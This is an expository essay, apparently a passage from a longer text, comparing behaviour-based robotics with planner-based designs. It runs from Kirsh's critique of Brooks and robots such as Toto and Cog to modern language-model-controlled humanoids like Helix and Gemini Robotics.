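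The starling researchers concluded that starlings recognise where other starlings are directing their attention. They had to assume that a live bird treats a robot in a starling's skin as another starling, and that they had correctly judged where the robot appeared to be looking, which is difficult because a starling's eyes are on the sides of its head. Even if both assumptions are correct, a bird could follow another's gaze simply because it tends to look where a nearby head is pointing. The experiment shows that the robot's gaze changes where the bird looks, but not whether the bird represents what another bird is attending to.

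## Could either approach explain what the other was built for?

Researchers built robot crickets and lobsters to test theories about particular animals. But Brooks thought they could extend behaviour-based AI to cover human intelligence, and he rejected the suggestion that he privately knew it would need a planner. Other roboticists kept the planner and tried to make it work in places where people move about and doors close.

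### What making tea requires

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) asked whether 97 per cent of human activity is concept-free, as he understood Brooks to claim. For Kirsh, someone has a concept if they can pick out a property that several things share and apply it to other things. Someone with the concept "red" understands that both apples and paint can be red, and can wonder whether a car they have never seen is red.

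Kirsh accepted that a creature can do a great deal without concepts. In a jigsaw puzzle, one of his examples, the player has to look hard but doesn't need to plan ahead, because a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move. Similarly, a robot might recognise doors by two corners in the right arrangement, as long as it stays upright and the type of door doesn't change. In both cases, what the player or robot can sense at that moment is enough to choose a good action.

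He listed five kinds of activity for which he thought this would not be enough:

- dealing with other agents, which often means predicting what they will do
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a future danger
- understanding a situation from someone else's point of view or from none in particular, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
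- creative activities, including much of language and music

Making tea for guests involves several of these. The host has to work out how many cups and biscuits to bring and stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. Simple control systems could then manage the pouring and stirring.

Kirsh also imagined a household robot choosing a midnight snack. A behaviour-based robot might open the refrigerator and select something according to whichever internal variable was higher, hunger or thirst. People's choices are more complicated. Kirsh, for example, would turn down an unappetising breakfast in exchange for a five-course lunch voucher, although the voucher isn't food and the lunch is hours away.

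A designer could add a module for vouchers and another for each new case. But Kirsh pointed out that the designer would be using concepts to work out the cases in advance, and the robot could not extend the list. If a robot's grasping module responds to the red streak and shiny circle of a Coke can, it won't help the robot pick up a coffee cup.

Kirsh's examples show what a behaviour-based theory of human intelligence would have to explain. They are less convincing as proof that it could not do so, because several of his arguments say only that it is hard to see how a robot would manage without concepts. Brooks claimed that recalling knowledge takes too long for most actions, and Kirsh admitted that nobody could settle this without measuring how long recall takes. Kirsh also concluded that the 97 per cent figure depends on how one counts abilities, since language lets people keep inventing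 new ones.

Brooks allowed that robots could have goals, expectations and even plans, but he denied that they needed a central store of symbols for a general reasoning program to search. He expected thought to emerge, without anyone programming it, as robots became able to deal with more complex surroundings. He called this an empirical question and conceded in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that nobody had yet built anything close to what many people dreamed of.

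### Finding places out of sight

Brooks's main example of a robot with a map but no central model was Toto, which Maja Matarić built in his laboratory. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Mataric, 1990) describes three layers of control. In the lowest layer, reflex-like rules together make the robot trace the edges of rooms and furniture. The middle layer uses the robot's sonar readings and movements to detect landmarks, such as walls or corridors. The top layer maps these landmarks.

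The map starts as a collection of identical, unused nodes, each a small group of state machines. When Toto finds a new landmark, a free node takes it over and links itself to the nodes for neighbouring landmarks. The nodes also work out the route. Suppose Toto is at landmark A and has to reach C, and it has already learned two ways there. One goes through B, with stretches of 3 and 4 metres, and the other through D, with two stretches of 5 metres. (These distances are invented.)

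1. The node for C sends out a signal, which spreads to B and D.
2. Each node adds the length of the link and passes the signal on.
3. The node for A receives a total of 7 metres by way of B and 10 by way of D.
4. Toto sets off towards B.

At each landmark, the local node supplies the next direction, and no module stores the whole route. Matarić reports that when the way is blocked, Toto detects the failure, changes its map and looks for another route. In this example, if somebody blocked the way from B to C, Toto would go back through A and D, travelling 13 metres.

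*Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* describes more than 40 trials of the robot Toto over two months in a cluttered office. A marker on Toto's base drew its path on the floor tiles. In about a third of the trials, noisy sensor readings caused Toto to follow a boundary without recognising it as a landmark. The method does not need precise sensors, but this is still a high error rate for a robot whose map consists of landmarks.

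Matarić supplied the reflexes, the kinds of landmark and the rules that the nodes followed, while Toto learned the layout of a particular office. It could then travel to a place it could not sense, which answers part of Kirsh's objection. However, Toto could use its map only to get around. A person who knows that two meeting rooms share a wall can infer that a party in one will disturb people in the other. Toto would have to combine its map with other knowledge to do that. Its representations could not be manipulated in this way, which Brooks presented as an achievement.

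Verschure's group gave their robots memory for sequences of events. Their series of models, called Distributed Adaptive Control, has three levels. The reactive level contains the robot's reflexes, and the adaptive level does the learning that lets it avoid obstacles before hitting them. Verschure and Althaus explain how the contextual level then builds on this learning:

1. While the robot moves, a short-term memory stores what it senses and does as a series of pairs.
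2. When the robot reaches a target, it copies the series into long-term memory.
3. Later, the robot compares its current sensor readings with all the stored pairs. The best match determines its next action and overrides the adaptive level.
4. The pair that came next in the stored series then becomes easier to match, so the robot tends to continue the series.
5. The pair that won also goes back into short-term memory, so the robot can join parts of old series into a new one.

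The researchers compared two versions in a simulated arena with obstacles and four targets. Over thousands of trials, the version without the contextual level found about two targets per collision. The version with this level, which used probability theory to choose among its memories, found more than four per collision.

They also tested the contextual level on a Khepera, a robot 55 millimetres across, in an enclosure about a metre square. A light marked the target in the centre, and coloured patches lay on the floor. After the robot had trained for about an hour, the experimenters switched off the light, and it still found its way to the centre because it had learned where the patches led. The designers had supplied the reflexes, the two internal states that made it approach or avoid things, and the memory mechanism.

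The simulation shows that memory improved this robot's performance, but it does not compare the robot with an animal or a planner. Kirsh had already accepted that a creature with memory could learn that one event follows another. He doubted that it could cope when the same situation might lead to several futures that called for different actions. The contextual level chooses among actions the robot has already performed, so it is unlikely to help much with a choice like the voucher for lunch.

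### Learning from people

Kirsh thought that concepts also help people take advice and learn by imitation. A hint often describes a task from another person's point of view, so the listener has to translate it. In 1993 Brooks's group at MIT began a project that could have addressed this. *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, gives the project's purpose as building a robot for exploring theories of human intelligence.

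The robot, Cog, had a human-like upper body that could move in 21 independent ways. It could see through cameras, hear, and sense its balance and the position of its limbs. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) argues that such a robot should develop as a child does, with each skill making the next one easier to learn.

Their clearest example is learning to point. Cog first learned which eye movement would bring an object from any part of its view to the centre. It then reused this knowledge to learn which arm movement would point at the object, so it had less to learn. The designers had supplied the body, the senses and the order of the lessons.

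The group also built separate robot heads like Cog's to study social skills. These heads could detect a face at the edge of the camera's view, turn towards it and find the eyes. They could also imitate a person's nod or shake of the head, but this is far from understanding somebody's advice about how to load a tea tray.

Brooks and Stein had planned a more direct test of the two approaches. They hoped to show that humanoids acting continuously on immediate sensory data would behave more like people than robots that built an elaborate model of the world would. A fair test would have needed both kinds of robot and some measure of how human their behaviour was, so Cog's ability to point could not show which kind was more human-like.

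Brooks and colleagues relied on psychology for evidence about people. In one experiment, Dana Ballard and others asked people to copy a pattern of blocks, and changed the display while they were looking away. People noticed only the most drastic changes. They seem to have kept looking back at the pattern instead of memorising all of it. This counts against the idea that people maintain a complete internal model of what is in front of them. But people could look at the blocks throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they plan for things that are absent.

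### Robots that make their own words

Luc Steels agreed with Brooks that robots could move around well without symbols, but thought this approach left out language and the memory of particular events. He proposed that robots should develop their own symbols, starting with words they could share, rather than have designers simply program them in.

He compared this to a path forming across a lawn. A few people take a short cut and wear down the grass, others follow the worn strip, and eventually everyone recognises it as the way across. A word can become established through use in the same way, without anyone planning it.

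In the Talking Heads experiment, the robots were movable cameras. Thousands of software agents took turns controlling them, and played "language games" in pairs:

1. Two agents look at the same scene, and one of them, the speaker, chooses an object.
2. The speaker finds a category that distinguishes this object from the others.
3. The speaker says the word that has worked best for this category. If it has no suitable word, it invents one.
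4. The hearer tries to identify the object.
5. If the game succeeds, that word gets a better score. If it fails, the agents may add a category or a word, and the hearer tries to work out what the speaker meant.

Steels and his colleagues supplied the rules of the game and the mechanisms for forming categories, inventing words and keeping score. The agents had no shared words or categories at the start. The researchers measured how often the games succeeded and how often agents used each competing word. Success typically rose quickly. One word came to dominate for each meaning because a word that more agents knew succeeded more often, so speakers chose it more.

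These words were connected to what the cameras recorded, so the experiment offers a small-scale answer to the symbol grounding problem. It is also a sufficiency test, because it shows that a population can agree on words without a central authority, though not that human languages began this way. Steels acknowledged that the agents did not yet use their words for planning, thinking or remembering, and that symbolic AI was still the only approach that handled such tasks.

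Gershenson wanted to build the whole route from adaptive behaviour to reasoning. He called the result a behaviour-based knowledge system, meaning an artificial creature that develops knowledge through its own behaviour and uses it to do better in its environment. Gershenson sets out five stages:

1. The creature forms concepts from regularities in what it perceives.
2. It connects these concepts to actions, which gives them meaning.
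3. It shares concepts with other creatures through language.
4. It manipulates concepts, which amounts to using logic.
5. Concepts develop over generations as part of a culture.

Gershenson thought that creatures might learn to manipulate concepts before they could share them. In his program, simulated animals grouped regularities in their sensor readings into data structures he called "koncepts", then grouped those into more general ones. Rewards strengthened the links between koncepts and useful actions. Gershenson supplied the sensors, the grouping method and the learning rule, but each animal acquired its own koncepts.

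The animals survived in their simple environment, but Gershenson's 2002 paper gives no figures, so it's unclear how much the koncepts helped. The program had reached only the first two stages. He was still developing tasks that might produce logic, and he planned to study communication.

Gershenson also defines a concept more broadly than Kirsh does, counting any generalisation from perceptions. Kirsh would also require the animal to combine it with other concepts and apply it to things that are not present. An animal could therefore pass Gershenson's first stage without having a concept in Kirsh's sense. They disagree much less about the fourth stage, where the creature has to manipulate its concepts, but the program had not reached that stage.

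Gershenson wanted to explain where knowledge comes from, which a knowledge-based system cannot do if a programmer typed the knowledge in. He did not expect his own systems to replace knowledge-based ones, which he thought would always be easier to manage.

### A planner above the reflexes

Kirsh describes driving home on "autopilot" until he reaches a junction where he must choose between a boulevard and the highway. Many roboticists of the 1990s divided a robot's work in a similar way. They kept the fast reactions of behaviour-based robots, put a planner above them, and connected the two with a layer in between. Jonathan Connell, who had built the can-collecting robot Herbert, adopted a version of this design in 1992.

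Erann Gat, another of its developers, distinguished the layers largely by what they remember:

| Layer | What it does | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Links sensors to motors many times a second | Almost nothing |
| Sequencer | Switches the controller's behaviours on and off and responds to failures | What has happened so far |
| Deliberator | Makes plans, taking as long as it needs | Predictions about the future |

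Suppose somebody tells such a robot to fetch a parcel from room 12. The example is invented but follows Gat's division of the work.

1. The deliberator finds room 12 on its map and plans a route: leave the office, turn left, follow the corridor to the third door and go in.
2. The sequencer starts with the first step. When the robot reaches the corridor, the sequencer switches on wall-following and begins to count doors.
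3. The controller steers along the wall. Somebody steps out, and the controller takes the robot around them without involving the other layers.
4. Further on, a trolley blocks the corridor. The controller stops the robot, and the sequencer detects that the next door has not appeared in the expected time. It makes the robot wait, then tries the other side.
5. If that fails too, the sequencer reports that the corridor is blocked. The deliberator looks for another route while the controller continues to avoid collisions.

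The deliberator can run for several seconds while the other layers keep working, whereas Shakey usually had to stop and wait for its software.

Designers differed about what to put in the middle layer. Jones (2001), in *HYSTE*, describes a robot that explores unknown places. Its middle layer builds maps, including a grid of evidence about which areas are occupied and a record of how places connect. The top layer uses these maps to choose a point in unexplored space, and the reactive layer drives the robot towards it. Fennema and Hanson (1995) criticised designs in which reasoning, perception and action were separate modules that rarely interacted. They found that interweaving the three more closely greatly reduced the computation a robot needed.

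Three-layer robots showed that planning and fast reactions could work together in one machine. They did not show that either could explain the other, because the designers supplied both. A programmer still had to connect the plan's symbols to the world, for example by deciding that "the third door" meant a certain series of sonar readings.

The design could still serve as a theory of how people combine habits with plans, but it would then have to predict their mistakes too. For example, a driver who means to stop at a shop may absent-mindedly go straight home. A three-layer robot would be a better model of that driver if it made the same mistake under the same conditions, even though the mistake would be a defect in a robot that fetches parcels.

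### Learned reasoning and learned control

In 2007, Steels wrote that even the impressive humanoids of the time lacked the symbolic intelligence needed for planning or conversation. He added that nobody had an adequate neural model of planning or of understanding language. Language models have since made that judgement out of date, and several companies now use them to direct robots.

Helix, which the American company Figure announced in February 2025, controls a humanoid robot with two neural networks. The larger one is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and passes a list of numbers to a much smaller network, which adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure announced Helix 02, which adds a still faster network for balance and whole-body movement. Helix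 02 therefore has three layers, like many robots of the 1990s, but all three are learned networks.

Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind released in September 2025, passes instructions between its two models in ordinary language. One of the company's examples is sorting rubbish according to local rules:

1. A reasoning model searches the internet for the recycling rules where the robot is.
2. It compares these rules with the objects in the camera's view and divides the job into steps.
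3. It sends each step as a short instruction, such as to put a can in a particular bin, to a second model that controls the robot.
4. The second model uses the instruction and the camera images to produce movements. It can also write out some reasoning of its own before it moves.
5. The reasoning model checks the result and decides what to do next.

These robots get most of their knowledge from training data. Shakey's programmers wrote down what each action would change, and Brooks's team designed each module and its connections. In a learned system, engineers choose the networks, the examples and the measure of success, and training adjusts the connections inside the networks. Figure used about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and had a vision-language model write a suitable instruction for each clip. NVIDIA started with a model already trained on text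 and images to build GR00T N1, its 2025 humanoid model, and trained it on human videos, computer-generated data and recordings from real robots.

Training on such broad data helps with Kirsh's problem of the can and the cup. Figure reported that a robot asked to "pick up the desert item" chose a toy cactus. No engineer had written a rule connecting cactuses with deserts. Kirsh would probably count this as using a concept, though one correct choice doesn't show how widely the robot could apply it.

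The drawback is that people can no longer read the robot's knowledge as they could read Shakey's 170 statements. No designer assigned meanings to the numbers that pass between Helix's networks. Gemini Robotics 1.5 produces readable instructions and reasoning, but experiments on language models have found that a model's written reasoning may not be what causes its actions.

Figure and NVIDIA call their slow and fast networks "System 2" and "System 1", psychologists' names for deliberate and intuitive thinking. The split is also practical, because a large model takes too long to produce each motor command. NVIDIA tested GR00T N1 on a real humanoid, where it succeeded in 76.8 per cent of attempts on average, against 46.4 per cent for an earlier method that learned from the same demonstrations. This is good evidence that NVIDIA's method works better on those tasks, but NVIDIA did not compare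 the robot's errors or delays with a person's, so the result isn't evidence that people think with two such systems.

Steels and Gershenson asked how a creature could get from moving around to having concepts. A modern robot like this doesn't test that, even as a sufficiency test. Its language model learned from text written by people who already had concepts, so the robot's success doesn't show that a creature could develop them without that help.

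To come closer to answering that question, researchers could train one robot with language and another only on images and movements, then compare which tasks each could do. If the second robot could navigate and grasp but could not plan for things that were not present, that would suggest that images and movements had not been enough to replace language. Comparing this robot with children who have not yet learned to talk would better test whether the same is true of people.
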